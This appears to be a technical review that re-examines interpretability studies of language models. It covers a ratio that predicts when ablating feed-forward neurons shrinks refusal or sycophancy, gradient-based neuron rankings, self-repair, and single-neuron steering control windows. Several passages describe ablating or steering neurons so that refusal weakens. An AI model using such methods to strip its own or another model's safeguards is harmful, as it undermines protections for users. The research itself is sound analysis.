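The main evidence for the ratio is a plot of 13 models, for which Liu and colleagues report an R² of 0.81 between a model's ratio and how much ablation shrinks its refusal gap. They found a different trend for sycophancy. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, ablation had no effect on the refusal gap but shrank the sycophancy gap by 58%. The R² is therefore evidence about refusal only, and gives little support for using one pair of thresholds for every behaviour.

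The paper's comparison of ranking methods lists both a ratio and a gap drop for six models, which allows a partial check of whether the ratio predicts the drop. Each drop below comes from ablating 50 neurons. The first figure for each model uses the paper's own ranking, and the second uses the best of three gradient-based rankings.

| Model | FFN/Skip ratio | Gap drop, perturbation probing | Gap drop, best gradient method |
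|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 56.9% | 63.0% |

The ratios are only weakly related to the perturbation-probing drops. A straight-line fit has an R² of about 0.11, which falls to almost exactly zero without Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-14B fits the rule worst, because it has the lowest ratio of the six models and the second-largest drop.

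This does not refute the published figure, because with only six models the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.66 to 0.90, and 0.90 corresponds to an R² of 0.81. The two columns may also describe different behaviours. The drops are for refusal, but the four Qwen ratios also appear in the paper's analysis of sycophancy. The paper also gives 0.62 as the highest refusal ratio of any model tested, which cannot be true if the 1.06 for Qwen2.5-7B is a refusal ratio.

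If the Qwen ratios are for sycophancy, they should be paired with the sycophancy drops instead. Liu and colleagues report both for five Qwen models with 200 neurons ablated, and these give an R² of about 0.40. That is higher than 0.11 but half the published value, and five models is again a very small sample. Neither calculation reproduces the published fit. A proper check would need the 13 pairs of values, with the behaviour stated for each.

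### One model, several ratios

The rule can recommend different methods for the same model, depending on which reported ratio is used. For Qwen3.5-4B, the ratio is 0.32 in one table, which favours neurons, and 0.14 in another, which favours injection. The recommendation also changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a ratio of 0.36 in the comparison above but 0.22 in the accompanying text. The two ratios for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.06 and 6.10, are far apart, but both are above 0.3, so the rule favours neurons either way. Some of these differences may come from different behaviours or prompts, since both affect the ratio, but the paper does not say so.

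Ablation can also have very different effects at the same ratio. It shrank the refusal gap by 39% in Gemma-3-4B but had no effect on language choice in Qwen3-4B, though both have a ratio of 0.20. In the same comparison of model families as Gemma, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal gap also shrank by 39%, with a ratio of 0.62.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 from these results, so the same results can't show how well the thresholds predict when removing neurons works. A fair test would fix the thresholds before applying them to new models and behaviours. It would also need models from more families, because models from one developer tend to share a design and training methods and are not fully independent cases.

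Unit 42 nevertheless proposes the ratio as a possible "safety fragility score" for comparing models before a company uses them. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the fit is hard to reproduce from the published numbers. Also, in the model studied most closely, a large drop in the gap changed the wording of refusals but produced little harmful compliance.

### The ratio does not identify the best neurons

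An ablation can fail because no small set of neurons controls the behaviour, or because the researcher picked the wrong neurons. The comparison with gradient methods shows that picking the wrong neurons does cause some failures.

Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with three alternatives. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit gap is to each neuron's activation. The second multiplies the gradient by the activation. The third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps, here 20, between a baseline and the neuron's actual activation. It is slower but accounts for changes in the gradient between the two.

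With 50 neurons ablated, perturbation probing was clearly best only in Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers worked on most. Integrated gradients was best in four of the other five models, and the methods were nearly tied in Qwen3.5-2B. With 10 neurons ablated, perturbation probing was best in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B. But in Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the 10 neurons it ranked highest slightly widened the gap that ablation was supposed to shrink.

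The ratio does not show which method to use. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B have similar ratios (0.57 and 0.62), but perturbation probing beat the best gradient method by about 10 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and lost by about 16 in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper explains this in two conflicting ways, saying in one place that perturbation probing's advantage increases with the ratio and in another that the model family determines which method wins, regardless of the ratio. Neither explanation fits the results well, since integrated gradients also won in two Qwen models.

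The measured gap drop depends on how the neurons are ranked, so the ranking method matters for the diagnostic. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching to integrated gradients raises the drop from 34% to 49%. Using the best ranking method for each model raises the R² across the six models only slightly, to about 0.16, so poor rankings alone don't explain the weak fit.

Eswar and colleagues also found that the best ranking method depends on the model. They removed rows of weights, mostly in the feed-forward layers, to make models refuse harmful requests more often. Integrated gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons in two small Llama models, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B it was level with a method that traces relevance backwards through the network. The top 1% of rows from the two methods overlapped by only 3–6%, yet removing either set increased refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing random rows from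 the same layers gave refusal rates 46 to 77 percentage points lower than removing the selected rows. Largely different sets of components can therefore produce the same effect, so if removing one set fails, removing another might still work.

Liu reports a result more favourable to the group's approach. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons from a simple gradient ranking included none of four neurons known to control refusal, while a search based on changes in activation found all four. But Liu did not test integrated gradients, the strongest competing method in the earlier comparison. Liu also usually finds such neurons with an activation-based search, which may have given that method an advantage here.

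### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a test of the FFN/Skip ratio by December 2026. Work on sycophancy offers some indirect evidence about whether neurons are the right target.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, retrained about 3% of what they call neurons in two Gemma-2 models to make them less sycophantic. In the smaller model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50% on questions about philosophy and about language technology, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. So a narrow edit can change sycophancy, but it can increase it on some topics. The study is not a replication, because it retrained weights instead of ablating neurons, and its "neurons" are coordinates of the feed-forward layer's input and output, not its hidden units.

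Other studies suggest that attention heads, which carry information between token positions, contribute to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used simple classifiers to look for signs of sycophancy in different parts of a model, including individual heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A small set of early heads carried the user's stated opinion to the position where the model answers. Ablating them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

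This is compatible with the neuron results. Early heads could bring in the user's opinion and later feed-forward neurons could help turn it into an answer, and Liu and colleagues shrank the sycophancy gap in Llama-3.1-8B by 41% with an intervention on 200 neurons. But someone who wants to reduce sycophancy could also remove the signal in attention before it reaches those neurons, an option the ratio leaves out.

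The details of the prompt matter too. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 most influential early heads stayed the same when the user named a wrong answer in a second message instead of the first, but only 4 did when the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative. The 30-question test on Qwen3.5-2B combined doubt with a specific wrong answer, so its result may not hold when a user only asks "Are you sure?"

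## What does a failed ablation or a successful steering test show?

Liu and colleagues classified language choice as a routing circuit because ablating its neurons had no effect, while injecting a direction switched the language. But ablating neurons can have no effect even when they contribute to a behaviour, and an injected direction can change the behaviour without resembling anything the model computes on its own.

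### Why removing important neurons can change nothing

The simplest reason for a failed ablation is that other neurons carry the same signal. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. They scored neurons on 10 million prompts, linked those that often scored highly on the same prompt, and tested the resulting groups on new prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After the word "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel.

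To see how each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues zeroed all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, except four that matter on many kinds of prompt, and then removed every possible combination of the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they shift.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
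|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest. With the other five removed, it keeps the divergence down to 0.68. Yet removing only this neuron has almost no effect, because the other five make up for it. A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would wrongly dismiss all six. Other groups have less redundancy. In one group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

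Ablating many neurons together, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem, but only if the list includes enough of the neurons that share the signal.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this after ablating single attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for individual attention heads in several models, although the repair was incomplete and varied from head to head. The latter paper traced part of the effect to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written, and so have less to erase when one of those components is ablated.

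Self-repair after an ablation can be substantial. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL reduced the margin in favour of the right answer by 0.97 logits less than the heads' direct contributions implied. Increased contributions from the remaining components accounted for 0.51 logits of this difference.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because ablation removes a signal that some later components always partly oppose, not because those components react to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 6 to a logit gap, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 2. Ablating the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the gap falls by 4 instead of 6. The model seems to have repaired a third of the damage, although the later neuron still follows the same rule.

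Ahmad and colleagues tested this on their true-or-false task by gradually weakening and then reversing the signal from the one or two main neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 responded at a steady rate, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others to within about 9% of each component's range. This is hard to reconcile with components that switch on only after damage. However, they had chosen components whose write directions clearly favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so opposition may be less common elsewhere.

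Self-repair may be another reason why the FFN/Skip ratio might predict successful ablation. No later layer can compensate for losing the last feed-forward layer's output, so a behaviour that depends heavily on that layer should be easier to disrupt.

One way to find backup components is to ablate the main ones and then look for others whose removal now matters more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used this approach to find heads to add to existing sets of attention heads in eight models. Adding these heads worked better than adding random ones in all eight models, but better than adding the next heads of the same type in only five.

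### The argument for steering instead

A model can also recover information by reading it again from another token. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to prefer steering to ablation. The paper studies how Google's Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant persona, the roles it plays and the characters in its stories.

They worked with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

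h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + a constant

Training keeps most of the coefficients f at zero for any one input. A feature is a direction d together with its coefficient. The sum has the same form as the one for neurons and their write directions, but the autoencoder learns its own directions. These often match recognisable concepts better than neurons do. The autoencoders in this study had about 65,000 features per layer.

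Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They suggest two explanations. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, so removing one leaves the rest in place. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can derive the behaviour again from another token. Adding a direction avoids both problems because the researcher doesn't need to find every feature and token that carries the information.

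Unlike ablation, which can miss things that matter to a behaviour, steering can make a direction seem to matter when it doesn't. When Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions in each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed their test for a consistent effect. The type of effect was more informative, since none of the random directions brought out the traits of the assistant persona and most had effects in too few settings to classify. A consistent change is therefore weak evidence about a direction's role unless random vectors of the same size fail to produce the same kind of change.

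### How many neurons does a circuit need?

Ablating a short list of neurons will fail if many neurons share the signal. Many researchers turned to SAE features because they believed neuron circuits would be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief in Llama-3.1-8B.

Their main task was making verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units in each of four versions of the task, and another 40 pairs to test the resulting circuits. Their measure, m, was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. They used mean ablation and scored each circuit in two ways:

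faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all units ablated) / (m in the full model − m with all units ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with all units ablated) / (m in the full model − m with all units ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If m is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

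Circuits of about 200 neurons, about as small as those built from SAE features, scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Arora and colleagues made this possible with two changes from earlier work. They used the feed-forward layer's hidden units instead of its output coordinates, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which uses linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps when tracing importance backwards. RelP produced better circuits in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Liu and colleagues did not include RelP when they compared ranking methods, so they may not have tested their method against the strongest alternative available.

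Two hundred is tiny compared with the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, but four times the 50 that Liu and colleagues usually ablated. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Agreement is also a simple grammatical task, so other behaviours may need more.

In a harder test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions fitted steps in the reasoning, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They sorted these into six groups and rescaled the activations of each. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron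 switched the answer from the capital to the state. Because they chose the neurons by hand, these results show that some neurons have clear roles, but not that the 23 account for the whole calculation.

Shilov and colleagues give a rough idea of how common small circuits are. A group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the feed-forward contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Many of the groups handled fixed phrases, grammar or formatting. Their search could have missed other groups, so the true share may be higher.

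### When a set of neurons works for the wrong reason

A set of neurons can affect an answer without carrying the information the answer depends on. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin on reworded questions, and on ten new ones, where the reduction was 24%.

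Zeroing the neurons removes a nearly constant boost that the model relies on, so these results don't show that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals. Yavuz also replaced the 12 activations with their averages over other capital questions (mean ablation), and with their values from a single other question (resampled ablation). Neither moved the margin noticeably. The activations were almost the same for every country, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12.

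The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for edits explains why the methods disagree. It places an edit at

2 × (midpoint of the two normal activations − new activation) / (difference between the two normal activations)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.4 for one answer and 2.6 for the other. On a scale where these normal activations are 1 and −1, zeroing the neuron puts it at 2 × 2.5 / 0.2 = 25, far outside the normal range. Mean ablation puts it near 0 on average, but can also have an extreme effect on a pair of prompts whose activations differ very little, because the calculation divides by that difference. The same neurons can therefore pass one kind of ablation test and fail another.

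Perturbation probing partly avoids this error because it gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activation stays the same when the prompt changes. The patching test Liu and colleagues ran for refusal also tests content better than zeroing does.

Yavuz's second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model must first identify Simba as the main character. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons on the simpler question about the main character and copied them into the run on the full question. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer (here, Simba) more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

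He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12. The smallest subset that switched the answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. As with refusal in the study by Eswar and colleagues, a set of neurons that switches the answer may be only one of several.

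The sets also applied to a narrow range of questions. The subsets had much the same relative effects when Yavuz reworded a question, but on other two-step questions the full sets typically shifted the margin by only 9–18% of its original size, compared with 152–189% on their own question. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues failed to disrupt factual recall. If each fact depends on different neurons, one list of 200 will miss most of them. Part of the effect was general disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by 85–92%.

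### Readable neurons and controlling neurons

Neurons that control a decision may hold no more of the relevant information than other neurons do. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both speech and text. The models were given people's descriptions of a picture, in either form, and classified each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. Zhao and colleagues selected sets of up to 0.5% of the neurons whose activity differed most between recordings that a model confidently classified as healthy and those it confidently classified as impaired.

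Five of the eight models performed well enough to include. In three of them, zeroing some of these neuron sets changed decisions much more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers. In one case, zeroing a set made the model misclassify 88% of the healthy speakers it had originally classified correctly, while zeroing random neurons did so for 16%.

Zhao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the diagnosis from neuron activations. They scored these by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen impaired speaker above a randomly chosen healthy one. The classifiers scored 0.92–0.97 with the selected neurons and about as well with random ones, compared with 0.67–0.84 for the models' own answers. Many neurons therefore carried information about the diagnosis, although only some had much control over the answer.

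The controlling neurons also mainly affected how readily the model answered "impaired" and did little to help it tell speakers apart. Ablating the four strongest sets left the ranking of speakers mostly the same, and adding one constant to every speaker's score accounted for 61–91% of the change.

A neuron can therefore be readable without controlling the behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues found this among components whose write directions clearly relate to truth or falsity. Apart from the one or two main neurons in each model, many of these components had no effect or opposed the verdict. The high-scoring language neurons in Qwen3-4B may be another example, but we can't tell from their failed ablation, because redundancy or self-repair would produce the same result.

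An ablation can also fail because it edits the wrong token position. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two speech models and found that zeroing the neurons only at the last prompt token had little effect, while zeroing them at all the earlier positions had nearly the full effect. Shilov and colleagues and Yavuz edited only the last position, so their methods would not detect neurons like these.

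### What a successful injection shows

A successful steering test shows that pushing activations along some direction is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this difference by first locating a piece of information that a model was known to use.

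Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They found a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that held this bit, and flipped the bit there without changing the written text. The model then calculated its next step from the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Editing a random subspace of the same size had this effect in about 2% of cases. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not forced a particular answer.

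They then steered the model on the first version of the task with a vector built from the average outputs of five attention heads. This produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes were very different, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Only 5.7–13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit.

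The vector was somewhat related to the bit, because it had more of its squared length in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions than the roughly 0.4% expected of a random vector. Shih and colleagues also did not rule out that later layers converted the added vector into the relevant change. Still, most of the vector lay outside the part of the residual stream that they had shown the model uses.

Their next experiment compared steering with the models' natural activations. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts with ten worked examples, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The task was putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen and translating English into Spanish for Llama. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer every time. Injecting a vector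 at one layer gave 54% of the improvement that copying gave in Qwen, and 82% in Llama.

However, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the vectors gave less than 2% of the improvement. Copying the natural activation at only that layer also gave less than 2%. Copying may have failed, as some ablations do, because later layers can read the shuffled examples again from earlier tokens, so this result does not prove that the natural activation is unimportant. The experiment covered only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

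The vector's length alone did not explain the results, and its direction mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had little effect or moved the answer the wrong way. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task gave 67% of the improvement, compared with 54% for the intended vector and 18% for a random one.

The same caution applies to Jalal-Kamali's clarifying-question vector, which was also very long. However, that study's ablation results are separate evidence that the model uses the direction.

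A successful injection is also weak evidence that ablating a single component will work. In the version of the state-tracking task where the bit edit controlled the next step in 80% of cases, blocking one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the version where it did so in 91% of cases, blocking the most important connection removed only 24% of the effect, and blocking four together removed 69%.

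### The four possible outcomes

The table assumes that random neurons and random vectors of the same size don't have the same effect.

| Ablation | Injection | What this supports | What this does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The behaviour depends at least partly on the ablated component, and the added vector is enough to produce it. The clarifying-question direction is an example. | That no other components could do the same job, or that the injected state resembles the natural one. |
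| Works | Fails | The behaviour needs something that the ablated component supplies. | That the component carries information specific to the behaviour, or that no other vector, layer or strength would work. |
| Fails | Works | A push along this direction is enough to change the behaviour, as with language choice in Qwen3-4B. | That the ablated neurons play no part, or that the model normally uses this direction. |
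| Fails | Fails | These particular edits do not control the behaviour on the prompts tested. | That no small set of neurons or single direction could control it. |

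## When can a single neuron control a behaviour?

Ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B had no effect on whether it answered in English or Chinese, but in June 2026 Liu switched the language by steering just one. Ablation only removes what a neuron already contributes, whereas a researcher can add any amount of its write direction.

Most neurons can't control a behaviour, however hard they are pushed. Liu uses two thresholds to explain which ones can. The trigger is the size of push at which the behaviour flips, if it flips at all, and the ceiling is the size at which the output collapses into repetition or gibberish. A neuron can control the behaviour if its trigger is below its ceiling. Liu calls this condition the control-window law, and the range between the two thresholds the control window.

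### How to measure a push

Let h be the residual stream at the neuron's layer, w the neuron's write direction and t the dose, meaning how much of w the researcher adds:

h after the push = h + t × w

Later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so they respond to its direction. The effect of the push therefore depends on how far it rotates the stream towards w. Liu measures this by the cosine of the angle between the stream and w, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

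Before the push, h and w are usually almost at right angles. The stream and the added vector then form two sides of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the cosine:

B = length of h / length of w

g = t / B

cosine = g / √(1 + g²)

B is the coherence budget, the dose at which the norm of the added vector equals that of the residual stream. Liu presents it as the single-neuron counterpart of the FFN/Skip ratio.

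Suppose h has length 100 and w has length 2, so B = 50. If the behaviour flips at a cosine of 0.3, g must be about 0.314, which means a dose of about 16. If the output collapses at 1.5 budgets, which is a dose of 75 and a cosine of 0.83, any dose between 16 and 75 should work. But in Google's Gemma-3-4B, the output collapses at only 0.31 budgets. With the same lengths, that is a dose of 15.5 and a cosine of about 0.30, so the output would collapse just before the behaviour flipped.

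Using the same dose for every neuron can be misleading. A dose of 50 is one budget in this example, but ten budgets for a neuron whose write direction is ten times as long. That neuron would seem only to break the output, even if a smaller dose would have controlled the behaviour. Liu found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that had only broken the output at a fixed dose but turned out to have a usable window.

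The formula matched the measured cosines to within 0.02 in six models. This confirms that the write directions are nearly at right angles to the stream, but it doesn't show that any behaviour will change.

The assumption that only direction matters is mostly right. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the residual streams of seven models. They did about as well when all the vectors had the same length, and little better than chance when they saw only the lengths. But length affected output quality. After a strong rotation, letting the vectors grow up to 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) by as much as a factor of 1.8.

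One likely reason is that each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original, so later updates have less effect when the stream is longer. A push of 1.5 budgets makes the stream 1.8 times as long, so this could affect Liu's results too.

### Switching arithmetic and language

In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu found a neuron in layer 19 that turns addition into multiplication. Given "3 + 4 =", the model normally adds, but with a large enough push it writes "3 × 4 = 12". The switch happens at a cosine of about 0.3, and the output begins to break down at about 0.75. The switch also happens when the prompt includes worked examples of addition. This is the clearest of Liu's cases because scoring it only requires checking whether the answer equals the product.

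The language neuron is in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Pushing it made the model answer all 12 English test prompts, such as "What is a computer?", in Chinese, even when the prompt included an instruction to answer in English. The trigger was at a cosine of 0.32 and the ceiling at 0.84. For each of the two switches, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer that had similar budgets. None of them flipped any prompt, so a push of this size is not enough without the right direction.

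The two switches take effect at different times. Within its window, the language neuron changes the first token. Near the window's lower edge it takes longer, and at a cosine of 0.20 the switch appeared only after 96 tokens. Across 13 doses, the arithmetic neuron never produced the product before the eighth token. Whether a researcher sees a switch therefore depends partly on how much of the answer they read. A logit gap measured at the first token, as in perturbation probing, would miss the arithmetic switch.

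Whether a neuron appears to control a behaviour also depends on how the researcher scores the answers. Above its ceiling, the language neuron still produces Chinese characters, but they form repetitive nonsense that would pass a simple character count. Similarly, Liu's experiments on refusal showed that the form of an answer can change without its substance changing.

*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) makes a similar edit, adding a fixed amount to one neuron's activation at every token to control a model's investment bias. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares strengths of amplification for sets of language neurons, building on earlier work that used such neurons to steer the output language. Arora and colleagues found many neurons related to particular languages in Llama-3.1-8B, but none that controlled the output language by itself. This doesn't contradict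 Liu's result, which is for a different model.

Single-neuron switches may also be rare. Liu looked for a neuron that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON instead of prose. Pushing 1,200 neurons one at a time produced no valid JSON. Liu then scored 57,344 neurons by how much they raised the logit of an opening bracket, and tested the 24 highest in each of four layers. Some made the model write the bracket, but the best produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. A search of another 1,200 neurons for one that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. These searches don't rule out a switch whose effect takes longer to appear or one that lies outside the neurons tested.

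### When does the output collapse?

Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of six models to find the ceiling, and later tested two more. Liu measured collapse by the share of adjacent word pairs in the output that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, Liu counted distinct characters instead. The collapse coefficient is the dose at which the output collapses, divided by B.

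| Model | Collapse coefficient | Ceiling (cosine) | Participation ratio | R² of collapse dose against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 | 0.25 |
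| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.97 |

Seven of the eight models collapse between 1.4 and 1.8 budgets on average, so 1.5 is a reasonable rule of thumb for them. This rule is less reliable for individual neurons. In Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation is about a third of the mean, so a typical neuron could collapse anywhere from 0.9 to 1.8 budgets. Within each model, B explains between a quarter (Phi) and nearly all (Gemma) of the variation in collapse dose (last column).

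Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its low participation ratio, which is roughly the number of dimensions that carry most of the residual stream's length. Gemma's is about one, so even a small push can overwhelm the information in the other dimensions. But the ratio does not predict the coefficient well for other models. Phi has the second-lowest ratio, yet it collapses at almost the same coefficient as Qwen3-4B. The correlation across the eight models is 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Anyone using a new family of models would need to measure its coefficient directly.

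Whether a push breaks the model's output depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) pushed Gemma-2-2B along a combination of three SAE features, and then along random directions by the same amount. On ordinary requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, 58% of replies broke down with the features, compared with 2% with the random directions. A limit on push size based on random neurons could therefore be too high for neurons whose directions carry meaning, which researchers are most likely to push.

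Text can also become very repetitive without meeting Liu's definition of collapse, which sets the threshold at 30% distinct word pairs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common checks for loops and very short replies detected no breakdown in some cases where word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

### Can the window be predicted?

The main test of the account used 15 refusal-related neurons in five models. Before pushing them, Liu recorded a predicted ceiling for 14 and an expected trigger for most of them, and classified each window as open or closed. Liu predicted no ceiling for the other neuron because it was expected only to break the output.

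The predicted ceilings were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.14, or about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers. But applying the 1.5-budget rule to every neuron outside Gemma, which predicts 0.83 for all of them, also gives an average error of 0.14. The test therefore supports this rule of thumb, but not Liu's finer adjustments for model and depth.

The verdicts were less successful. Liu was right about 11 of the 15 windows, but predicting that every window was open would have been right for 10. Both windows that Liu correctly predicted to be closed were in Gemma. Predicting that only the Gemma windows were closed would have been right for 12.

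The trigger was also hard to predict. Liu expected a cosine of 0.45 for almost every neuron, based on earlier results for refusal, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70 among the nine neurons with both a predicted and a measured trigger. For two neurons with the same budget, the doses at the two ends of that range differ more than fourfold.

The budget B does not affect whether a window is open. If the two thresholds are fixed cosines, a neuron with twice the budget needs twice the dose both to flip the behaviour and to collapse the output, so B cancels out. This undermines Liu's suggestion that control is easier in later layers because budgets are larger there. Researchers can still use the budget to choose which doses to try.

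### Three ways a window can close

Liu identifies three reasons why a neuron may fail to control a behaviour:

- The output collapses before the behaviour flips. This happens in Gemma-3-4B, where the ceiling is about 0.30 and refusal needs about 0.45.
- The model limits how far a neuron can push. Because of Gemma's rescaling of the feed-forward output, even very high activations produced a cosine of at most 0.19. Injecting the write direction straight into the stream avoids this limit, but the output then collapses at the low ceiling.
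- The behaviour doesn't respond at any dose that leaves the output coherent. Liu found this for two neurons in very late layers of Qwen models, and suggests that too few layers remained to turn the push into a change of behaviour.

Depth alone can't explain the late neurons. The Llama neuron that looked destructive at a fixed dose is in the last layer, so no later layers can build on its effect, yet its window was open. A neuron's position may matter less than whether its write direction suits the behaviour.

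### Is the law just a definition?

In Liu's sense, a neuron controls a behaviour if pushing it changes the behaviour while the output is still coherent. The law that the trigger must be below the ceiling nearly restates this definition. Liu acknowledges this but argues that the law has empirical content, because both thresholds can be estimated before anyone pushes the neuron and the estimates can turn out to be wrong.

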